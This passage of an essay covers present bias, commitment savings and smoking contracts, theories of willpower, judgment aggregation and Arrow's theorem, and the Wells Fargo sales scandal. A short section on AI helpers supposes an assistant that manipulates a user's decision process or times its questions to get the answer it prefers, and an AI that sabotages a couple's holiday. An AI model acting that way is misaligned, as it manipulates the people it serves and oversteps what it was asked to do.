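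Ashraf and colleagues also tested whether people whose preferences switch were more likely to tie up their money. They asked clients to choose between 200 pesos today and 300 in a month, and about fifteen minutes later between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27% were less patient about the near choice than the distant one, as Ainslie's curve predicts. But about 20% were less patient about the distant one, which no theory of temptation predicts, so much of the switching may be noise. Women who switched in the direction Ainslie's curve predicts were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, while the effect for men was small and not significant. Switching in the opposite direction was not associated with opening the account, which is some evidence that the predicted switching was more than noise.

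The women may have had another reason to lock their money away. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances after receiving the offer. A husband can't persuade his wife to withdraw money that is locked away. If the women wanted the account for that reason, their choice is little evidence that they were at odds with their later selves.

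A smoker who bets that he will quit has fewer motives of this sort. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, had the bank's staff approach smokers in the street and offer some of them a contract. Those who signed paid at least 50 pesos into an account without interest and could add to it over six months, usually through a collector who visited weekly. Then they took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or stayed away. Eleven percent signed, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

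The smokers who received the offer, including the large majority who declined it, were about three points more likely than a control group to pass the test. This test was not hard to cheat, because clients knew the date weeks ahead and could pass by abstaining for a few days. Giné and colleagues therefore put more weight on a second test six months later, which came with only a day or two of warning and had no deposit riding on it. The difference was then 3.4 to 5.7 points, depending on how they counted people who couldn't be found or refused. Between 9% and 15% of the control group had stopped smoking, so the offer raised the rate by more than a third. (Karlan was president of a company that offers such contracts online and Zinman advised it, as the paper discloses.)

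Nobody knows how much of the effect came from the deposits and how much from the collectors' visits, according to *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. The bank gave a third group cards with off-putting pictures of what smoking does, but the cards had no effect.

Two thirds of the smokers who signed failed the test and lost their deposits. Giné and colleagues suggest that some may have known the odds and used the contract to make a serious attempt, and they found that those who failed had deposited less. But many smokers presumably overestimated themselves. They signed because they foresaw their weakness, but they didn't see that the contract was too weak to stop them. Strotz divides people into those who notice the inconsistency and those who don't. This leaves out people who notice it but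 underestimate it, and commitment can make them worse off than if they had never tried.

### How strong present bias is

Later studies mostly use a simpler formula than Ainslie's. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, a person discounts exponentially but multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by an additional factor β. If β is 1, she keeps her plans, and the further β falls below 1, the more she favours the present.

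*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, estimates β at 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards, the estimate is 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86). Estimates for choices about when to do unpleasant work fall between those for money and those for things people consume. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examines 220 estimates from 28 articles in which people divided a sum between an earlier and a later payment. It also finds present bias on average, with wide variation between studies and a modest tendency to over-report the bias.

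These averages are far milder than the example above. The woman with a k of 0.25 would take 50 now over anything less than 175 in ten days. If we ignore ordinary discounting over so short a time, someone with a β of 0.94 would take 50 now only if the later reward were less than about 53, and someone with a β of 0.75 only if it were less than about 67. Either person's preference would switch only if the larger reward lay between 50 and their respective limit. The difference between money and other rewards makes sense, since people needn't spend a payment on the day they receive it, but they enjoy a cake or a cigarette as they consume it. So the average person's plans are fairly safe when the stakes are clearly unequal, but at risk when the options are close in value and one of them is a pleasure available now, as in many daily decisions.

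### One self or many

Strotz concluded that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the yearly income from an estate and everyone knows the eldest will die next. The eldest can put the estate into a trust that his successors can't break, or spend heavily on his favourites while he has the chance. If this comparison is right, deciding what would be best for one person over her life is as hard as weighing one brother's happiness against another's.

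Ainslie developed the idea into a theory of willpower. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he describes a person's successive selves as bargaining with each other. Each wants the others to be patient but wants to make an exception for itself. This puts them in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but all do worse if everyone cheats than if no one does. They reach a truce by treating today's choice as a precedent. If the woman gives in today, she has reason to expect to give in next time.

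A precedent helps because it leads her to compare two series of rewards instead of two single ones. Suppose she must choose between 50 now and 100 in ten days, and that the same choice will come up every ten days, ten times in all. If she considers only today's choice, the 50 is worth 50 to her and the 100 only 28.6. But if she believes that today's choice will settle all ten, the ten small rewards are worth 97.1 to her now by Ainslie's formula and the ten large ones 98.0, so she waits. With nine choices, she would still take the 50. An exponential discounter gains nothing by grouping her choices, because she ranks every pair the same way.

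This also explains why a resolution holds only as long as the person believes that a lapse would set a precedent. If she can tell herself that tonight is a special occasion, she treats it as a single choice rather than part of a series, and she takes the 50. Ainslie thinks this is why people find it easier to keep a rule with a clear boundary, such as never drinking, than one that leaves room for argument, such as drinking in moderation.

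In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a person's unity is a practical matter. A person has one body and can do only one thing with it at a time, so she has to settle conflicts among her desires. When she deliberates, she regards herself as something over and above her desires that chooses between them, and she needs a principle for choosing. Most of what she might want to do also takes time, so to do it she has to regard the person who will finish it as herself.

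Korsgaard's later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) gives an example of what happens otherwise. A student called Jeremy sits down to study, feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a shop for a book he saw in the window, but before he finds it he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without having the beer, and the headache keeps him from studying. He followed each impulse as it came and got nothing he set out for. On Korsgaard's view, Jeremy hardly acts as an agent, and he would have to achieve unity by governing himself according to principles.

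Ainslie and Korsgaard disagree about what gives a rule its authority. For Ainslie, a rule is only as strong as the future rewards that depend on it. If the woman knew that today's choice was the last of its kind, she would have no motive to wait. Korsgaard would say that the woman's principle applies to the last choice too, and that someone who drops it when it no longer benefits her was never governing herself by it. But Korsgaard can't show in this way that the woman should have had that principle. "Take whatever pleasure is at hand" is also a principle, and someone who followed it faithfully would be as unified as the steep exponential discounter who never saves. The smokers' trial doesn't settle the disagreement. People remained abstinent half a year after the bank had returned their money, perhaps because each had a record worth protecting, because they had come to see themselves as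 non-smokers, or because withdrawal was over.

Neither theory requires a person to literally be several selves. Players in an actual repeated game can punish each other, but the woman's past self is gone and can't punish her. Her truce depends on what she believes about her own future conduct, and one person can hold that belief about herself. Korsgaard's theory requires even less, only that an agent can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, even if no deeper fact makes her one person.

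The demand for commitment doesn't establish multiple selves either, because models of temptation also predict it, as Ashraf and colleagues point out. In these models, a person may have the same preferences throughout and avoid the cake shop because resisting cake is unpleasant. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* argues that each such model has a time-consistent counterpart that predicts the same behaviour. If that is right, we can't tell whether someone keeps changing her mind just by observing what she consumes and saves.

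*The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) argues that a person who cares properly about her future will be inconsistent over time. It says that a forward-looking person should take account of her overall well-being in all future periods, which includes how she will feel then about what is still to come. Suppose that on Monday she gives half weight to her well-being on Tuesday and quarter weight to her well-being on Wednesday, and that on Tuesday she will give half weight to Wednesday. On Monday, a pleasure on Tuesday then has a weight of 0.5. An equal pleasure on Wednesday has 0.25 directly and another 0.25 through Tuesday's anticipation of it, so it also has 0.5. She is therefore indifferent between the two on Monday, but on Tuesday she gives the immediate pleasure twice the weight of the later one, so she may not keep a plan she made on Monday.

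### Which self a helper should serve

Suppose the woman has an assistant, human or artificial, who controls which reward she gets. Twenty days ahead, she asks for the 100, but on the day she asks for the 50. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar use a toy model that divides a person into parts and a rule for combining what the parts want. They distinguish three ways of serving someone like her.

The assistant can follow her stated choice. They object that this neglects whatever her way of choosing neglects, as with the man whose productivity assistant made him care less about his family. A capable assistant would also learn how she makes her choices, and could then win her approval by changing that process. With a woman whose preferences switch, it could get whichever answer it liked without changing the process, by choosing when to ask.

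It can instead serve her parts, for example by working out a better bargain between them than she could. This may override how she weighs them, as with the AI that booked a dreadful holiday to break up a couple. On such bargains, the post cites a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, it must over time give priority to the party whose beliefs best predict the machine's observations. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar find this somewhat cruel, because a part of a person that is bad at forecasting would lose its influence even if there was nothing wrong with what it wanted.

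The third option is to model the whole person, including her parts, her beliefs about the world and how she makes decisions, and then presumably to work out what she would choose if she could think for longer. But some of her values may be easier to represent or compute than others, and nobody knows which would gain influence. The result may depend more on how the model learns than on what she wanted, and it could reproduce either of the earlier failures.

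A reader called avturchin proposed that AI should stop guessing at people's values and do what they say without causing damage. Kulveit replied that this is roughly the first option again. An assistant needs a fairly complex model of a person to understand what she says, and since almost any action carries some risk of damage, a strict rule against causing damage would forbid it to do anything.

Strotz's partial answer to conflicts over time was to trust a person to divide her resources among future dates, and let her bind herself to the result, as long as none of those dates was close. For the woman with the two rewards, this means taking her instructions while the 50 is still more than six days away. The proposal is attractive because immediate temptation doesn't affect the preferences she has then, and she will endorse them again once the temptation has passed. But people can also misjudge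 in advance, as the smokers who lost their deposits did, and the later self may know things that the earlier one didn't. The Green Bank's accounts offered a sensible compromise by letting a client take her money back if she had a hospital bill, but not if she had only changed her mind.

### Users who teach a recommender the wrong lesson

Like many automated helpers, a music or video service tracks what people do instead of asking for instructions, and it offers them more of what holds their attention. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user of such a service as having a deliberate part, which decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part, which determines how long she then stays. In the model, the service is designed to keep her there as long as possible.

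One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a certain singer. If she puts the singer on, she listens for a long time and gets less done. The service treats the long session as evidence that she wants more of the same. To correct this, she has to refuse the singer often enough that calm music produces more listening time on average. If she typically stays 30 minutes with the singer and 10 with calm music, she must accept the singer less than a third of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up music she enjoys.

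Whether refusing is worth it depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose the singer is worth 8 to her each time and calm music 10, and that the service has so many users who really do want the singer that it will offer him by default. If she always accepts, she gets 8 at every step. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but the service can tell that she isn't one of those users and gives her 10 from the next step on. With r for the value of an item and γ for the factor by which she discounts each further step, refusing is better when γ × r(calm) > r(singer), so here γ must exceed 0.8. Shirali converts this into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps she takes into account:

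1/(1 − γ) > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

She needs a horizon of more than 5 steps. If the singer were worth 9 to her instead of 8, she would need more than 10 steps. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the service ends up training her.

Shirali then adds a button that is slightly annoying to press and has no effect except to show the service that the user doesn't want this kind of item. She no longer has to refuse the singer outright to make her point. She can press the button and still accept him almost a third of the time. If pressing it costs her 0.5, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to about 3.9. In general, it falls by the proportion

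[r(singer)/r(calm)] × [time with calm music/time with the singer] − cost/r(calm)

which is about 22% here. The formula also implies that the button helps least where the temptation is greatest. If the singer held her for 100 minutes instead of 30, the needed horizon would fall by only 3%.

This is a mathematical model without data from real users. It assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the service knows their strategies. It also assumes that they discount exponentially, so their plans stay consistent over time and the conflict is only between their parts. Present bias would make matters worse. Suppose each step is a day and the woman has the average β of 0.75 for rewards other than money. If she refuses the singer today but not tomorrow, she gives up 8 today for 10 tomorrow, which is worth at most 7.5 to her now. So however far ahead she looks, she will prefer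 to start refusing tomorrow, and when tomorrow comes she will put it off again. The button hardly helps. If she presses it today and accepts the singer a third of the time, she gets about 2.2 now and 10 tomorrow. If she waits until tomorrow to press it, she gets 8 now and 2.2 then. Waiting gains her 5.8 today and loses her 7.8 tomorrow, which is worth at most 5.9 to her now, so she would press it today only if she hardly discounted tomorrow any further. A setting that let her choose tomorrow's music today would serve her better, because she prefers calm music whenever neither option is immediate.

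## A court whose judges are consistent and whose verdicts are not

A court is easier to study than a person. Its parts are judges who write down their votes, while it is hard to establish what a person's parts want, or whether she has parts at all. Courts also show that an agent can be inconsistent without temptation, carelessness or a change of mind, because a court can contradict itself even if every judge reasons flawlessly.

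In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) take an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
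| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the court follows the majority on every question, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. This happens because different judges make up the two majorities for "yes". Judges 1 and 3 believe there was a contract, judges 2 and 3 believe he broke one, and only judge 3 believes both.

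Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons about connected questions. A promotions committee, for example, might have to decide whether a candidate is qualified, whether she is experienced and whether to promote her.

### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Something similar can happen when a group ranks options. The Marquis de Condorcet described the classic case in 1785. One voter ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

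Majority voting might simply be a bad method. The economist Kenneth Arrow therefore asked whether any method could do better. In the modern version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he required five things of a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
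- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the group always adopts.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank A and B.

Arrow proved that when a group of two or more people has at least three options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Three voters are enough to show the difficulty if we also require the procedure to treat all voters alike and all options alike. The group's ranking of A and B can then depend only on how many voters prefer each. When two prefer A and one prefers B, the group can rank A higher, rank B higher or declare a tie. If the larger side always wins, Condorcet's voters produce their cycle, and if the smaller side always wins, they produce the same cycle in reverse, so a two-to-one split must be a tie. But suppose the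 voters' rankings are B A C, A B C and A C B. A leads B and B leads C, each by two votes to one, so the group must rank A equal to B and B equal to C. It must then rank A equal to C, although all three voters prefer A to C. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it replaces equal treatment with the much weaker requirement that there be no dictator.

Independence is the condition that familiar voting methods tend to break. Under the method of Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, each voter gives two points to her favourite of three options, one to the next and none to the last. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the two then change their ranking to B, A, C, A wins with 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

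One could defend Borda's result by arguing that the two voters who originally put C between B and A probably cared more about the difference. Arrow would have rejected this argument because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His procedures therefore use no information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another.

### The same problem with yes-or-no questions

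List and Pettit proved a comparable result for groups that answer connected questions. They wanted the group's judgments to be complete (for every claim, it accepts either the claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). They assumed that every member's judgments already have these properties, and set three conditions for the procedure:

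- Universal domain: it works for any combination of such members.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on its members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

No procedure satisfies all these conditions, and the case of the three judges nearly proves it. The claims "there was a contract", "he broke it" and "he isn't liable" have two supporters each. By anonymity and systematicity, claims with equally many supporters must get the same answer, so the court accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that he is liable. That implies there was a contract, a claim the court has not accepted. The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, one who says yes to contract, breach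 and liability and one who says no to all three. With an even number, the judges can divide equally over whether the defendant is liable, and the court must then accept both answers or neither.

The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so requiring two thirds or unanimity doesn't avoid the result. The only way to avoid it is to give up one of the conditions or one of the properties.

### What each way out costs

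The court can vote only on the premises, contract and breach, and derive its verdict from the results. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't. This gives up systematicity, because the court no longer counts votes on liability. In another, more extreme example from List and Pettit, three employees own their company and consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises. Each premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and the company gives up the pay rise, although all three employees oppose this. The procedure also gives members a reason to misreport their views. If judge 1 cares mainly about clearing the defendant, she can vote that there was no contract, and the court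 will find him not liable.

The court can instead vote only on the conclusion. The defendant is then found not liable, as most of the judges think he should be, and the court can't contradict itself because it has answered only one question. But it has no reasons to give for its verdict. If someone else sues over the same contract, the court has made no finding on whether the contract exists. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) argue that it may be logically impossible to align reasons and outcomes in a group decision.

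A fixed order of questions is a more general solution. The court votes on the questions one at a time, and skips the vote when earlier answers already settle a question. It never contradicts itself, but the order determines what it believes:

| Order of questions | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? | Majority overruled on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contract, breach, liability | yes | yes | yes | liability |
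| contract, liability, breach | yes | no | no | breach |
| breach, liability, contract | no | yes | no | contract |

In a court, the law gives the questions a natural order, since liability depends on the other two. In other groups, members may disagree about which questions are basic. As List and Pettit note, one person's conclusion may be another's premise. Whoever sets the agenda can then choose the outcome without changing anyone's vote.

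The group can also let some members decide some questions, which gives up anonymity. If one person decides everything, the group is as consistent as she is, but the others have no say. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which someone steps in only when the votes conflict, and the others can appeal. They compare this to the role of company directors. Dividing questions among specialists has the same weakness as voting on premises, though it seems fairer. If each of the three employees decides one question, and would answer yes to it, they again give up a pay rise that they all want to keep.

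Higher thresholds solve the problem but leave questions open. Suppose the court must answer three questions and accepts an answer only if more than two thirds of its judges support it. Fewer than a third of the judges then reject each accepted answer, so at least one judge accepts them all. Since she is consistent, the accepted answers are too. But each majority in our example is exactly two thirds, so the court would decide nothing, even though it has to rule for one side.

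A court with an odd number of judges needs no special procedure to keep its verdicts consistent if the judges can be arranged in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. The middle judge is then in the majority every time, so the majority's answers are as consistent as hers. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but nothing guarantees it.

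List and Pettit consider only yes-or-no judgments. A court could instead average its judges' degrees of confidence. If our three judges are certain of their answers, the average is a 2/3 probability that there was a contract, 2/3 that he broke it, and 1/3 that he is liable. These probabilities are consistent, because they are what you would believe if you thought that exactly one judge was right about everything and that each was equally likely to be that judge. But the court still has to turn them into findings, and if it accepts whatever is more likely than not, it gets the majority's contradictory answers again.

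### When a group becomes an agent

A group that never votes on connected questions at the same meeting may still run into the dilemma over time. In Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Its three members all think the budget has to balance:

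| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more on the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no, less |
| Member B | no | no, less | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

If the party follows the majority each time, it promises something that none of its members believes possible. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't accept this, because inconsistent judgments lead to actions that defeat each other, and a party that kept making such promises would become a laughing-stock. It can't always fix this by dropping an earlier promise, because then nobody would take its promises seriously. So it will often have to let its past decisions settle new ones. In September, that means refusing to spend more on the rest, although two of its three members want to.

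On Pettit's view, a group that enforces consistency in this way is itself an agent. It has aims, forms judgments, keeps or revises them for reasons, and acts on them. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued that to talk of a group's beliefs is only to talk about what most of its members believe. The employees are a counterexample, since their company decides to give up the pay rise even though no member thinks it should at the time. Pettit thinks the members' judgments and the procedures they accept fully determine what the group judges, so no mysterious group mind is needed. He still calls such groups persons, because they state commitments that others can hold them to. By contrast, if an opinion poll shows that the public wants lower taxes and higher spending, nobody can accuse the public of breaking its word. Pettit concedes that these groups have no perception or feeling, and are persons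 of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

The argument shows that we can't work out what the company is committed to by asking each employee about the pay rise. This holds even if the decision to give up the pay rise still belongs to the employees, as one could argue, since they accepted the procedure that produced it. The argument establishes less about whether the company is a person. It is hard to see how a group could choose to become consistent before it was an agent, so the credit for its unity seems to belong to its members.

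The example also shows that coherence can undermine other forms of self-alignment. The company's judgments are consistent, and its action follows from its own procedure. But if the employees' votes express what they want, every employee would prefer to keep the pay rise, so the company's action is misaligned with all of its parts and isn't even Pareto optimal.

Such a company may well not carry out its decision. Philosophers use the term akrasia, or weakness of will, for an agent's failure to do what its own judgments require. In *Akrasia, collective and individual*, Pettit calls an agent akratic if its beliefs, desires or intentions require some response and it fails to respond although nothing abnormal prevents it. His definition differs slightly from the everyday one because it excludes compulsions and overwhelming temptation. He argues that a group can be akratic if it has bound itself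 to be consistent, but that a mere collection of people can't be, nor can a group that only adds up its members' votes.

Suppose that when the money arrives, the employees hold a new vote and pay themselves the rise. The company is then akratic on this definition, but no employee is weak-willed, since each has always voted as she thought best. Pettit describes akrasia as a constitutional disorder, a failure to achieve the unity that an agent claims for itself when it states its commitments. He draws on Korsgaard's account of individual agency and thinks the lesson carries over to people. If he is right, when a person breaks a resolution, each of her parts may be working normally, but she may lack an arrangement that makes her past decisions binding.

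### One mind with several criteria

A person who judges options by several criteria resembles an electorate if each criterion produces a ranking of the options, as each voter does. Some of May's students, when choosing a marriage partner, in effect held Condorcet's election with intelligence, looks and wealth as the voters. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to the individual in a 1986 essay, *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. The Faust of the title complains that two souls live in his breast.

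*Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau, 2013) examines the philosopher Samir Okasha's version of the argument. A scientist chooses between theories by how well they fit the data, how simple they are and how much they cover. Her method should work however these criteria rank the theories. It should prefer a theory that is better on every criterion, let no single criterion always decide, and compare any two theories only by how the criteria rank those two. By Arrow's theorem, no method that always yields a ranking meets all these conditions.

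She could let one criterion dictate. This wouldn't be unfair to anyone, as it would be in an election, but it would make her a worse scientist. Real data contain errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parameters can match every error. If she always chooses by fit, regardless of simplicity, she will choose such theories, and they will predict new data badly.

The main reply is that a single mind may have the information Arrow left out. He thought one person's strength of preference could not be compared with another's, but all of these criteria belong to the same person. Suppose a woman scores three flats on what matters to her:

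| | Commute | Quiet | Rent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 10 | 5 | 6 | 21 |
| Flat B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Flat C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |

The criteria rank the flats as Condorcet's voters ranked their options. A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. But the totals put A first, C second and B last, because A's advantage on the commute is much larger than its disadvantages. Adding scores works for any combination of scores, respects unanimity, has no dictator and compares two flats without reference to others. It can do all this despite Arrow's theorem only because it uses more information than rankings.

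For this to work, she needs to know how large the differences are on each criterion and how much a point on one is worth in points on another. If a point for quiet counted five times as much, the totals would be 41 for A, 45 for B and 42 for C, and B would win. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if we can measure strength of preference for each voter but can't compare it between voters, and the same holds for criteria.

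The reply therefore works where there is a principled exchange rate. Statisticians have one in the Akaike Information Criterion, which scores a model by its fit and its number of parameters. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data by more than 1. But the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that in important historical disputes, scientists had only rankings to go by. When Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, his idea of fitness was vague and he had no account of how heredity works, so nobody could have calculated how well his theory fitted the data. The woman who has made it a rule not to drink may be in a similar position. She can say that the wine appeals to her more than the beer, but there may be no fact about how many points her rule is worth against the wine's appeal. The part of her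 that craves the wine would also presumably set a different rate from the part that made the rule.

Comparable criteria make a consistent ranking possible but don't guarantee one. A person who can compare strengths across criteria may still combine them in a way that leads them to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as can happen in Tversky's model, which adds up advantages and disadvantages.

Another reply is that unrestricted domain doesn't hold for a person's criteria. Voters can change their minds about the same candidates, but how quiet a flat is depends on the flat. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that a person's criteria can't rank the same options in just any order, because the rankings depend on what the options are like. Morreau illustrates this with a simple model in which two criteria, simplicity and fit with the data, rank seven theories. There are 47,293 ways to rank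 seven things if ties are possible, so two criteria could in principle produce more than two billion combinations. At most 511 can occur in the model, because the theories' simplicity never changes and there are only 511 possible bodies of data for them to fit. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Morreau (2015) argues that Okasha's argument also fails for real cases such as the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy.

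Hurley's objection helps most with a single decision. Morreau himself proved a variant of Arrow's theorem that applies when the criteria rank different sets of options in sufficiently varied ways, even if they don't rank the same options in every possible way. He found that this much variety can occur even in his simple model. The woman can settle on a ranking if she only has to choose among these three flats, but if she wants one rule for every flat she might ever see, and has only rankings to go on, she may face much the same limits as Condorcet's voters.

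## A company that worked against its own aims: Wells Fargo

The three employees who gave up their pay rise work at an imaginary company where everyone votes openly on every question. Real companies decide few things by open vote. People who never vote on a bank's aims do most of its work, and they respond to whatever their managers measure. Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, said it served its customers, while thousands of its employees opened accounts in customers' names without asking them.

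The most detailed account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned. Their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were also judging their own conduct, and Bloxham objected in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017) that, with minor exceptions, the directors ignored the board's central part in the scandal. On her lawyers' advice, Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, refused to be interviewed.

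### How the goals worked

Wells Fargo had a Vision & Values statement to guide its largely independent divisions, and its training taught staff that manipulation and dishonesty went against its core values. But the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, thought of itself as a sales organisation, more like a department store than a service. It relied on cross-selling, which means selling existing customers more products, such as savings accounts and credit cards. Tolstedt and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, raised the sales goals until 2013. People in the bank called the goals "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to reach them.

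Managers passed the goals down to branches and ranked the branches against each other. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Those who fell short risked a poor performance rating, and many feared for their jobs. Every January, the bank set higher daily targets in a campaign called Jump into January, and some areas allowed no paid leave or training that month.

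Accounts that nobody wanted made the next goal harder to reach, because each year's goal was based on the previous year's total. Suppose a branch's customers want 90 new accounts a year and the branch opens 100 in the first year. If the goal then rises by 10% a year and demand stays the same, the branch must open 20 unwanted accounts to meet it in the second year, 31 in the third and 43 in the fourth.

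Some bankers talked customers into accounts they didn't need, or signed up their own relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. Others opened accounts without the customer's knowledge. The bank tried to monitor quality by tracking the funding rate, the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. It eventually tied some pay to this rate. Bankers then moved money from a customer's old account into the new one to make it look funded. Some also entered false phone numbers so that the bank's surveyors couldn't reach customers who might complain.

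### The warnings

The leaders had known of such practices for years. In 2002, the bank's investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had been cheating in a sales campaign, in some cases by issuing debit cards without customers' consent. In 2004, a manager in the investigations group reported that cheating cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Staff felt they couldn't meet their goals honestly and were afraid of losing their jobs, so the manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the goals. The chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer received this report, but a later memorandum to Tolstedt left out the report's contents.

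Tolstedt also knew the danger. In the same year, she wrote to John Stumpf, who became chief executive in 2007, that a bank that looked at only one metric was inviting "low value, unfunded bad cross sell".

In 2012, Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told the chief risk officer that the sales goals were unrealistic. Tolstedt ordered her to stop talking to him. A team from human resources and other departments also recommended against raising the goals further, and the bank lowered them slightly for 2013.

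Meanwhile, the bank dismissed the people it caught, about 1% of the division's staff each year. When Stumpf saw this figure in late 2013, after the *Los Angeles Times* had begun to report on the practices, he took it as good news because he thought it meant that 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the figure left out anyone the bank hadn't caught, and the bank was catching more people each year.

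In May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, a board committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed. Internal investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. A draft paper for the committee said 1%, but someone deleted the figure during a conference call, and nobody interviewed about the call remembered why. The directors heard of only 230 dismissals, from a single investigation. They learned from the settlements of September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices since the start of 2011.

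Those settlements required the bank to pay $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $50 million to Los Angeles, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*. The bank estimated at the time that employees had opened roughly 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised.

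Five days after the settlements, the bank announced that it would end its sales goals. Stumpf resigned in October. The board dismissed five senior executives of the Community Bank for cause and withheld or reclaimed more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders.

In 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and risk management. The cap was $1.95 trillion in assets (Schroeder and Anand, 2025, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*). The bank also had to replace three directors (ICBA, 2025, *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo*). The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, but kept the order's other provisions in force until the bank met the conditions for ending them (Federal Reserve, 2025).

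### Managers, measures and coalitions

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in 1976 why managers don't always do what a company's owners want. A manager who owns the whole company bears the full cost of every dollar he wastes. If he sells 95% of the shares, a wasted dollar costs him five cents and the other owners 95. The owners can pay to have him watched, and he can pay to guarantee his good conduct, but at some point another dollar spent on either saves less than a dollar. So even a well-run company will tolerate some conduct its owners don't want.

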